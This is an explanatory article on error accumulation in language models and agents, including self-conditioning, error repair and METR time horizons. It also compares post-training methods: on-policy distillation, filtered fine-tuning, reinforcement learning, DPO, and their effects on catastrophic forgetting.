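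Models generally find long inputs harder, which could explain the decline without any accumulation of errors. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, smaller models still did worse than on the first turn, so length matters. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters had almost no trouble with length alone, but wrong answers in the history still lowered their accuracy.

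Self-conditioning differs from the kart's failure, which happened because its mistakes led to views that were rare in its training data. A language model's training text contains plenty of mistakes, and a document with many wrong sums is likely to contain more. Even a perfect predictor would therefore make errors more often after a history full of errors. That would explain why larger models, which predict better, still do so. On this account, self-conditioning is at least as much a consequence of the likelihood objective as of unfamiliar prefixes.

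Later experiments found the same effect in other settings. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports performance drops of 10% to 62% when the conversation already contains wrong answers, and the drop grows with the number of mistakes. In its multiple-choice tests, the wrong answers were picked at random from the options, so models can be misled by mistakes they would have been unlikely to make themselves. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

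### The effect of reasoning before answering

Sinha and colleagues got a different result with versions of Qwen3 that had learned through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before each answer. These models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why models with reasoning showed less self-conditioning. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Alternatively, they may not have used the history, since their reasoning never referred to their earlier answers. The second explanation has some support, because deleting the history also reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning. Telling those models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

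Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could complete in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not complete more than six at 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 with reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. For GPT-5, that is about one uncorrected error in ten thousand steps. These models date from 2025, and the task is very simple.

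Reasoning does not always help a model get past an earlier mistake, even when the model recognizes it. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models saw a wrong draft before solving a puzzle in which four given numbers must be combined to make 24. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the model had explicitly and correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Some models, such as the Nemotron family, partly recovered or even did better than with no draft, but others, such as GPT-OSS-20B, still did much worse. The results may differ from those on the addition task because a running total can be recalculated, while a wrong draft of a puzzle suggests particular steps that are hard to ignore.

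### How often agents repair their errors

An agent is a language model that acts through software, for example by clicking on web pages or editing files, and sees the result of each action. Seeing these results can help it discover its errors, an opportunity that a model writing plain text doesn't have. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of such agents and identified 1,403 errors, on average more than one per run. Two language models proposed the error labels, and three researchers checked each label.

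The agents repaired 725 of these errors without outside help. They repaired 54.8% of the errors on desktop tasks, and half of those repairs took no more than two steps. On web tasks, which used a different model and set-up, they repaired 32.8%. Newer models did better on the desktop tasks where all three models made errors, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet repairing 43.8% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repairing 64.4%.

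Whether an agent repaired its errors was closely related to whether it finished the job.

| Errors repaired during the run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

This is a correlation, and easier tasks probably have errors that are easier to repair. The same caution applies to another of their findings, which seems to contradict self-conditioning. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of other types. The model may learn something useful from a history that contains a mistake and its correction, whereas the histories in the addition task contained only mistakes.

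If any unrepaired error ruins the task, an agent that repairs 54.8% of its errors, as observed in the data, can work about 2.2 times longer before it fails than it could without repairing any. At 64.4%, it can work about 2.8 times longer. This gain is useful, but to progress from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of a full day, an agent must also make fewer errors or repair nearly all of them.

Removing mistakes from the record helped in the addition task, but an agent's mistakes also change its environment. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from invented histories with no environment behind them. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, erasing the record of the deletion does not restore the file, and the agent has no way of knowing why it is missing.

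### Day-long tasks and the exponential formula

The evaluation organisation METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in hours of work for a human expert, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks. The model's predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours.

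These figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for just five of those. Even so, the figures suggest how rare fatal errors must now be. Suppose a 12-hour task takes an agent 100,000 tokens, an invented but modest number. To succeed half the time, its fatal error rate can be at most about 0.0007% per token.

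Agents' success rates often fall exponentially with task length, as in LeCun's formula, though the formula's pessimism has held up less well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data fitted well with a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent with a 12-hour half-life would complete about 94% of one-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and a quarter of 24-hour tasks. Ord took the constant risk as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested for exponential decay in more than 10,000 runs on tasks of adjustable length, and found that it fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then dropped off sharply.

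Other analyses of METR's data found that the risk of failure seems to fall as a task goes on, and Ord has since adopted this view. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data cannot establish this either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. For example, if half of the tasks had a half-life of one hour and the other half had a half-life of ten hours, the overall risk of failure would fall over time even though the risk within each task stayed constant.

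| Task length | Average success rate | Prediction from the one-hour rate, if all tasks had the same half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 72% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 56% | 51% |
| 4 hours | 41% | 26% |
| 8 hours | 29% | 7% |

The average success rate falls more slowly than a single half-life would predict because the hard tasks have already failed at the longer lengths, leaving mainly the easy ones. This makes the risk of failure appear to decline, and it could also hide a risk that rises within each task.

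According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) observed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that an agent's repeated runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Much of the failure therefore depends on whether the agent can do that particular task at all, and less on bad luck during a run. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI systems as tasks that take people 30 minutes, so the time people need is a poor measure of the number of steps at which an agent might go wrong.

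Longer tasks can also be harder from the start. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao asked for either a certain number of steps or twice as many, and compared accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest single cause. A drop in success on long tasks therefore doesn't prove that earlier errors caused later ones.

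LeCun's argument assumes that an error can't be undone, and this is its assumption that most clearly fails. Agents make errors in most long runs but repair many of them, so the relevant rate is that of unrepaired errors, which has fallen far enough for day-long tasks. The argument's assumption of a constant error rate is also doubtful, but this is less reassuring, because self-conditioning raises the rate during a task.

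A model can repair an error only if it finds out that something is wrong, which is easiest when a program fails to run or a test fails. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update includes much longer tasks and shows continued rapid progress, but that models remain weaker where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The article credits reinforcement learning for the gains in coding and mathematics. The success of coding agents is therefore evidence against the claim that models which write one token at a time are bound to fail, but it does not show that a model trained only on demonstrations would have learned to repair its errors equally well.

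## Whether the gain comes from the reward or from training on the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning, which gets much of the credit for coding agents, differs from SFT in both who writes the training text and what gets scored. That gives four combinations:

| Who wrote the text | A target for each token | A score for the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| Others, in advance | SFT | Offline preference training, such as direct preference optimisation |
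| The model, during training | On-policy distillation | Reinforcement learning, including RLHF |

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also sorts methods first by who wrote the text. It counts responses from an earlier version of the model as written by others. Preference data often consist of such responses, which are closer to what the current model would write than a contractor's demonstrations are, so the rows differ by degree.

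RLHF moves from the top left of the table to the bottom right. One suggestion from 2024 is that much of its gain may come only from reducing exposure bias, which is the move from the top row to the bottom. RLHF can surpass its demonstrations only if the reward model is accurate enough and the demonstrations leave room for improvement. Over-optimisation is a reason to doubt the reward model's accuracy, and developers now take great care over demonstrations, so there may be little room to improve on them. If either condition fails, the remaining benefit would be practice on the model's own text, which a developer could get without a reward.

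### On-policy distillation step by step

On-policy distillation is the best test of this suggestion, because it trains the model on its own text without scoring whole responses. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns from text that a stronger teacher model wrote, which is a form of SFT. The on-policy version works as follows:

1. The student, usually after some SFT, writes a response to a prompt.
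2. The teacher processes that response and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every prefix. It writes nothing, so a single pass over the text is enough.
3. The training program compares the two sets of probabilities at each prefix and computes the reverse KL divergence, with the student first and the teacher second.
4. An update to the student's parameters reduces this divergence, and the student writes new responses.

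With $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The average is over the student's own responses, so the prefixes that it produces most often count most.

Suppose the student has written "The capital is" and the teacher is nearly sure of the answer. The teacher's probabilities below are invented.

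| Next word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Log of teacher's over student's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.35 | 0.97 | +1.02 |
| Sydney | 0.55 | 0.02 | −3.31 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The last column works as a reward for each word, and the negative of its average over the student's choices is the KL divergence, 1.70. If the student generates "Sydney", almost the whole penalty falls on that word, since the teacher also assigns high probability to "The", "capital" and "is". A single reward for the whole response would have lowered the probability of all four words. The method is DAgger with a language model as the expert, and it works for text because labeling every prefix is inexpensive with a model but not with a contractor.

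Most versions of on-policy distillation treat the student's prefixes as fixed when they compute the update, so the update ignores how a token affects the ones after it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a blog post from October 2025, reports that including these later effects did not improve results. In one of its examples, a question about ice cubes in a frying pan looks like arithmetic, but the answer is zero because the ice melts. The student did the arithmetic, and the teacher's largest penalties fell on tokens that began the misleading steps. The wrong final answer got no penalty because it was entirely predictable from the text before it.

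### The same teacher on different text

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, ran the comparison that comes closest to changing only the source of the training text. They used T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million that had already been through SFT. The students learned from the same teacher's probabilities in both conditions, on a fixed set of texts in one and on text they generated themselves in the other.

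Averaged over student sizes, training on the students' own text improved them 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. For summarisation and arithmetic, the on-policy runs used the same direction of KL divergence as standard distillation, so the direction cannot explain the larger gains. The runs also used no reward, so the most likely cause is training on the students' own outputs.

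Experiments that varied the share of student-written text support this. On arithmetic problems, training entirely on the student's own solutions beat training on the fixed solutions or on a mixture of the two. In summarisation, the smallest student did better after training on its own summaries of 5% of the articles, with no human summaries, than after standard distillation on the full dataset. After training on general instructions, the method's gains on two broad test suites were smaller, at 2 and 1 percentage points. The answers in those tests are short, so a model has little chance to go wrong by continuing from its own earlier text.

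Gu, Dong and colleagues (*MiniLLM*, 2023) also trained students on their own text, but used reverse KL divergence instead of the usual forward KL. They used a policy gradient in which each token's reward includes its effect on later tokens. The table gives results on 252 prompts modelled on user requests. GPT-4 scored each response and a reference answer, and the figures are the model's total score as a percentage of the reference answers' total.

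| Training | OPT, 1.3B student | LLaMA, 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on human responses | 37.7 | 69.2 |
| Teacher's probabilities on human responses | 36.0 | 70.5 |
| SFT on the teacher's responses | 36.6 | 71.5 |
| MiniLLM | 47.0 | 73.1 |
| The 13B teacher itself | 56.1 | 75.5 |

For the OPT student, better targets on text it hadn't written made no difference, while MiniLLM closed about half of the gap to the teacher. Some of this gain probably comes from the direction of the KL divergence. Responses in this test were sampled at an unchanged temperature, where Agarwal and colleagues found that reverse KL helps most because it concentrates probability on fewer responses. The difference between the two directions shrank at lower temperatures.

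Gu and colleagues' results count against Thinking Machines Lab's claim that this training signal is "unhackable". The lab's reason is that a low divergence always means the teacher gives a high probability to the student's behaviour. But Gu and colleagues' students, especially small ones, sometimes produced repeated phrases that the teacher also gave a high probability. Their objective also favoured short responses so strongly that students produced empty ones. They had to mix some of the teacher's probabilities into the student's sampling and correct for length.

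In the blog post's own experiment, the student was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 60% on the AIME 2024 math competition after SFT on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. By extrapolation, SFT would have needed around 2 million prompts to reach the same score, and 9 to 30 times as much compute as distillation. This comparison is less clean than that of Agarwal and colleagues, because the SFT responses came from a different model than the teacher.

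### When the teacher gets lost too

A teacher model trained on good text may give poor guidance on a weak student's text. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this by training a 0.6-billion-parameter student on only part of each of its own responses. Training on the first 30% of the tokens worked about as well as training on all of them, while training on the last 30% produced almost no improvement.

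This is probably because the teacher's advice gets worse as the student's response goes on. When researchers had the teacher take over partway through a response, its rate of correct answers came closer to the student's own the longer the student's part was. A reward model has a similar problem when it scores unfamiliar text.

The paper's remedy gives a token less weight the more the student and teacher models have disagreed about the tokens before it. With this weighting, a 4-billion-parameter student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher scored 49.3% on AIME 2025 after ten training steps, compared with 42.4% without it. The advantage shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7 by the end of training, so the unhelpful late tokens mostly slowed learning.

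This result doesn't fit well with the usual explanation, that training on a model's own text helps mainly by teaching it to recover from mistakes. If that were so, the later tokens should be valuable, since most mistakes have happened by then. Instead, the benefit seems to come largely from correcting the particular mistakes that the student tends to make. This still requires the student's own text, because a fixed dataset cannot show which mistakes those are. But it differs from the kart example, where DAgger taught the program to get back to the middle of the road.

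A stronger teacher is not enough either. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the teacher and student need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must be able to do something the student has not already encountered in training. The teacher doesn't have to be a larger model, though. In GRAFT, Gao and colleagues' tool-planning method, it is a copy of the student with access to the correct plan.

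### Fine-tuning on the model's best samples

A developer can also train a model on its own text with the ordinary SFT loss. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a program or reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the best ones. The cycle then repeats with the fine-tuned model.

This looks like supervised learning, but when the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, it is also reinforcement learning. The developer samples $y$ from the current model, takes an SFT step if the response is correct, and otherwise does nothing. The average update is

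$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \;=\; \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

On the left, the factor $r$ filters the model's outputs, and the rest is the SFT gradient. The right side is the gradient of the expected reward, by the same identity used in REINFORCE. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) call this method "1–0 Reinforce" and note that it is equivalent to SFT on the model's own correct answers.

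In the Canberra example, the model draws the right word 35% of the time, and the SFT step raises that word's raw score by 0.65. The other 65% of draws change nothing, so the average increase per draw is 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.23, the same as in the earlier table for REINFORCE. If the developer keeps sampling until every training batch is full of correct responses, the average increase is 0.65 again. This divides the average update by the model's success rate $p$ on the prompt, which gives the gradient of $\log p$ instead of $p$. The two gradients have the same direction for any single prompt, but the gradient of $\log p$ puts more weight on hard prompts.

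The equivalence also holds in reverse. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary SFT as reward-weighted training on a fixed dataset where every response has a reward of 1. The two methods therefore share a loss function and differ only in the text they train on, so SFT's limit comes from its fixed data.

If a model already answers every prompt correctly, training it on its own responses produces an average update of zero, whatever their wording, but training it with the same loss on another writer's correct responses pushes it towards that writer's wording. The complaint that likelihood treats wording and facts alike therefore applies to likelihood training on fixed demonstrations. When the model writes the responses and a judge filters them, wording affects the average update only if it affects the judge's decision.

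The equality holds only while the samples come from the current model. After one update, the remaining responses in a batch come from a slightly older model, and after several passes over the same batch the method is close to SFT on a fixed dataset.

Equal averages also do not guarantee equal results. According to *Agent Q* (2024), fine-tuning on filtered samples tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly in reasoning. One reason is noise. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, samples several responses to each prompt and scores each against the group's average, which pushes the model away from wrong responses. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with plain REINFORCE under a 0/1 reward. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two methods improved instruction following by similar amounts,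 18.4 and 17.8 points, but on an arithmetic puzzle GRPO gained 60.4 points and REINFORCE only 7.5.

### What the reward adds

Fine-tuning on filtered samples still uses a reward, so its success does not show that training on the model's own text is enough to produce the gain. To isolate the reward's effect, a study has to compare methods that all train on the model's own text.

Thinking Machines Lab trained a base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result as a teacher and distilled it into a fresh copy of the base model. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps, while distillation reached the same level in fewer than 10, with 50 to 100 times less computation. A target for each token was a far more efficient signal than one score per response. But the teacher's only advantage over the base model came from what it had learned from the reward. The lab's post describes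 reinforcement learning as a search for good strategies, which distillation can then pass on with little computation.

The same applies to a comparison by Qwen3's developers that the post quotes. From a starting score of 55.0% on AIME 2024, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 processor hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. A developer who has a strong teacher should use it, but whoever trains the strongest model has no stronger teacher to use.

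A reward can also help a student model outperform its teacher. Agarwal and colleagues added a reward to their summarisation training, using a separate model to score whether each summary followed from its article. The student's summaries became more factually consistent than those of the teacher, which was 12 times larger. When the researchers gave more weight to distillation, the summaries overlapped more with the human references, but their consistency improved less. The student wrote the training text throughout, so the extra consistency came from the reward.

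In another experiment, the reward did harm until a teacher restrained it. *Distill Where the Student Goes*, the paper on answering questions in many languages from English documents, combines both signals in its objective:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average reverse KL divergence from student to teacher over the tokens of the response. It replaces the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The reward adds up three scores, for using the right language, overlapping with a reference answer, and satisfying an AI judge. With the reward alone, the rate at which models stayed in the right language sometimes fell, by up to about 27 percentage points, even though the reward included this. Training on its own outputs therefore did not protect the model from a badly balanced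 reward. Adding the teacher term prevented these drops, and the combination did better overall than either signal alone.

These results partly support the suggestion about RLHF. When the goal is to match a good teacher, training on the student's own text can roughly double the improvement without any reward. But a model without exposure bias would at best write like its demonstrators, whereas Stiennon and colleagues' feedback model did better than the human-written summaries, and its summaries were too short for exposure bias to matter much. Nobody has measured how much of the gain in a general assistant such as InstructGPT comes from the reward and how much from training on the model's own outputs. The obvious experiment would need people to supply probabilities for every next token, which they cannot do.

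### Why training on the model's own text forgets less

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues studied it by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then testing it on unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the best trade-offs that reinforcement learning and SFT could each achieve. Older abilities hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task, but they declined with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

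Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own text and pushes it away from wrong responses. To separate these two effects, the team compared four methods on the science questions.

| | Learns only from correct responses | Also learns from wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Text by others | SFT | SimPO, an offline preference method |
| The model's own text | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |

1–0 Reinforce forgot about as little as GRPO, and SimPO about as much as SFT. The protection therefore came from the model's own text.

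Their explanation is that a task usually has many correct solutions, and that training on the model's own text favours the ones closest to what it already does. Let $p$ be the starting model's chance of answering a prompt correctly. For any distribution $q$ that contains only correct responses,

$$D(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = D\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big) - \log p$$

The first term on the right is zero only if $q$ keeps the correct responses in the same proportions as the starting model. Filtering the model's own samples for correctness produces this distribution. Suppose a model answers correctly in a short style 30% of the time, correctly in a formal style 5% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Filtering gives a target 1.05 nats from the starting model, while equally correct demonstrations written only in the formal style give a target 3.00 nats away.

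Shenfeld and colleagues found that this kind of distance predicts forgetting. They measured the KL divergence between the starting and final models using only prompts from the new task. In a small image-labelling experiment, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both SFT and reinforcement learning. In the language models, it explained 71%. The best predictor was the divergence with the starting model first, whereas the proof concerns the opposite order. That order did almost as well in the image experiment, at 93%.

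If forgetting depends on how far the model moves from its starting point, SFT on fixed data that keeps it close should also cause little forgetting, and it did. In the image experiment, the team could calculate which correct labels were closest to the starting model, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. Training on text by another author therefore doesn't harm older abilities if the text is close enough to what the model would have written.

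Chen and colleagues confirmed the main result with other models and tasks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost on average on tasks it was not trained on. A negative number is a small improvement.

| Training | Trained on instruction following | Trained on general knowledge | Trained on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a larger model's correct responses | 27.8 | 38.5 | 36.4 |
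| REINFORCE | 7.7 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| GRPO | 3.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty for moving away from the starting model rarely made a difference, so the penalty was not the main reason for the reduced forgetting. But both studies used rewards that a program can check. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on a learned reward instead, scores on several public tests fell, so training on the model's own text does not always prevent forgetting.

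In a simulation, Chen and colleagues found that whether SFT or reinforcement learning keeps old behaviour better depends on the shape of the model's distribution. When the model is a single bell curve that has to move from an old task to a new one, SFT keeps more. The direction of KL divergence that SFT minimizes seems to predict this, since it spreads probability widely. But when the model has one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, reinforcement learning can move the second and leave the first alone, while SFT takes probability from the old curve to cover the new target. A large language model has many separate abilities, so it is probably more like the second case.

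Chen and colleagues also challenge Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation, reporting that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. In one experiment, they had the starting model write responses once, then ran SFT on the correct ones. By the formula above, this is the correct target closest to the starting model, yet the model still forgot a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. When the model instead wrote new responses at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and did as well on the new task as with ordinary SFT.

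Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may move a model away from the target distribution even when the training data are drawn from it. Thinking Machines Lab ran SFT on a model's own unfiltered samples, where the average update should be zero, but instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. According to the post, each finite batch differs a little from the model's true distribution, so each update changes the model slightly. The remaining samples then come from an earlier version of the model, and the errors build up. Drawing fresh samples from the model as it changes prevents this.

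On-policy distillation can also restore abilities lost during SFT. Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen3 model on a mixture of internal company documents and chat data, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. The team then applied on-policy distillation on general chat prompts, with the original model as the teacher. Without a reward for either ability, the instruction-following score recovered to 83% and the score on company questions rose to 41%.

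## Whether supervised or offline training can match reinforcement learning

On-policy distillation trains a model on its own outputs without scoring whole responses. Developers can instead train a model on judgements of whole responses in a fixed dataset, without having it generate any responses during training. If this offline training worked as well as reinforcement learning, the argument about objectives would justify collecting human judgements but not using reinforcement learning.

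### DPO: learning from comparisons without a reward model

The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from the 2023 paper *Direct Preference Optimization*. It starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which is the starting model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. The derivation has three steps:

1. Take the logarithm of that formula and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

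2. Put this into the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and so cancels.
3. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, and make people's recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

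Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the usual loss for a reward model, with the policy's own log-probabilities in place of a separate score. Training is therefore a classification problem, in which the model learns to tell the preferred response from the rejected one. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the model ranks wrongly. Without this weighting, the model can degenerate.

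DPO fixes one of the two mismatches, since people compare whole responses and the loss uses the probability of each whole response. The other mismatch remains because the responses can come from any source. The loss also depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. With $\beta = 0.5$, two very different results of training have the same loss for the earlier responses "The capital is Canberra." and "The capital is Sydney."

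| | Canberra response | Sydney response | Everything else | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| One possible result | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Another possible result | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.977 | 0.38 |

In the last row, the model almost never writes either response. The loss contains no information about what the model writes instead, but a developer would see it immediately by sampling from the model.

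DPO did well in its first tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with PPO, the reinforcement learning method that Stiennon and colleagues used. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. The rejected summaries mattered, because SFT on the preferred ones alone brought no significant improvement.

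The PPO baseline may have been weak. In the dialogue experiment, the researchers could not find a prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat the untuned base model.

### The same loss on fixed and fresh responses

A fairer test keeps the loss the same and changes only where the responses come from. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such a test in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), using IPO, a close relative of DPO. An 11-billion-parameter "gold" model stood in for human judges and labelled four public datasets of response pairs, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The team trained the offline policies, which had 770 million parameters, directly on these pairs. For the online policies, they trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same pairs, then used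 it to label fresh responses as the policy generated them.

Policies trained online and offline both eventually over-optimised, but at the same KL divergence, online training generally gave better responses. Its best result was also higher on all four datasets, with a larger advantage for summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning cannot explain this advantage, because the team tried many settings for offline training and only one for online. However, they did not equalise computation, and online training uses more.

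Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations, including that fresh responses help because they are more varied. If so, an offline learner should do equally well with a copy of them. The team saved every response and label from the online runs. Training on this record in its original order repeats the online run exactly. When they shuffled it, most of the online advantage disappeared on three of the four datasets, although the responses and labels were the same. Slight shuffling did no harm. Responses therefore seem most useful at the stage of training when the model might have written them.

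The team also built a dataset of response pairs from the final online policies, which wrote far better responses than the SFT model, and had the gold model label the pairs. Offline training on this data improved the SFT model only slightly, because the labels compared excellent responses with each other and did not show the model what was wrong with its own.

The offline policies learned to rank 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, as their loss trained them to do, while the online policies stayed near or below 50%. Yet the online policies wrote better responses. Across the experiments, an offline policy's ranking accuracy had little relation to the quality of the responses it wrote. The probability of the preferred responses also fell during training, most clearly in the offline runs, as in the last row of the Canberra table.

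The gap persisted with larger policies and with a loss closer to that of SFT. Tang and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time, and they used the same gold model to label the data and to score the results.

### Why fresh responses should not help in theory

These results are odd because the online learner has no extra human judgements. Its preference model learned only from the comparisons used in offline training, and text that the policy writes cannot add information about what people like. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that online and offline training have the same solution under ideal conditions.

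A simplified version, with $\beta = 1$ and an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, takes only a few lines. Suppose that every reward model has the form $r(y) = \log\pi(y)$ for some policy $\pi$ that the developer could have trained. Fitting the comparisons then selects $\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that an offline method would have found from the same data. Reinforcement learning on this reward maximises

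$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y) - \log\pi(y)\big] = -D(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

which is highest when $\pi = \hat\pi$. The detour through a reward model leads back to the offline solution. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO with the usual KL penalty.

The theorem assumes perfect optimisation and reward models that can represent exactly the same judgements as policies. The second assumption is somewhat realistic, because developers usually build both from the same network. To test whether the equivalence holds in practice, the team trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss with identical settings throughout. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new training pair. GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries.

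| Training | 1.4B model, win rate | 2.8B model, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Offline training produced most of the improvement over SFT, but a gap of about six points remained at both model sizes. An extra pass over the data did not close the gap for the smaller model. The bottom row is the hardest to reconcile with the theorem, because a reward model could still improve the policy despite being trained on the same comparisons the policy had already used.

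### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the benefit of online training before settling on one. Nearly tripling the online data by adding new prompts hardly changed the result, so the benefit did not come from the number of examples. It also did not depend on the reward model having seen more varied text, because a round of online training still improved on offline DPO when all the comparisons used responses from the SFT model alone. Better control of the distance from the starting model is probably part of the explanation, but adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO had not closed the gap in earlier work.

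Their preferred explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. They give the example of a maze, where a few successful and failed routes are enough to learn the rule "reach the exit without passing through a wall", but a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. Similarly, to choose a token well, a language model must in effect take account of every way the response could continue, while a judge sees the finished text.

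If neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples, a reward model can find a good rule before a policy trained on the same comparisons can find good behaviour. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that do well under that rule, while an offline method searches a much larger set, many of which fit the comparisons equally well. On this account, the online method uses limited data better, so its advantage should disappear with unlimited comparisons. In experiments reported in the paper's first version, however, the gap between the methods stayed at about 10 to 12 points as the dataset grew within the range tested.

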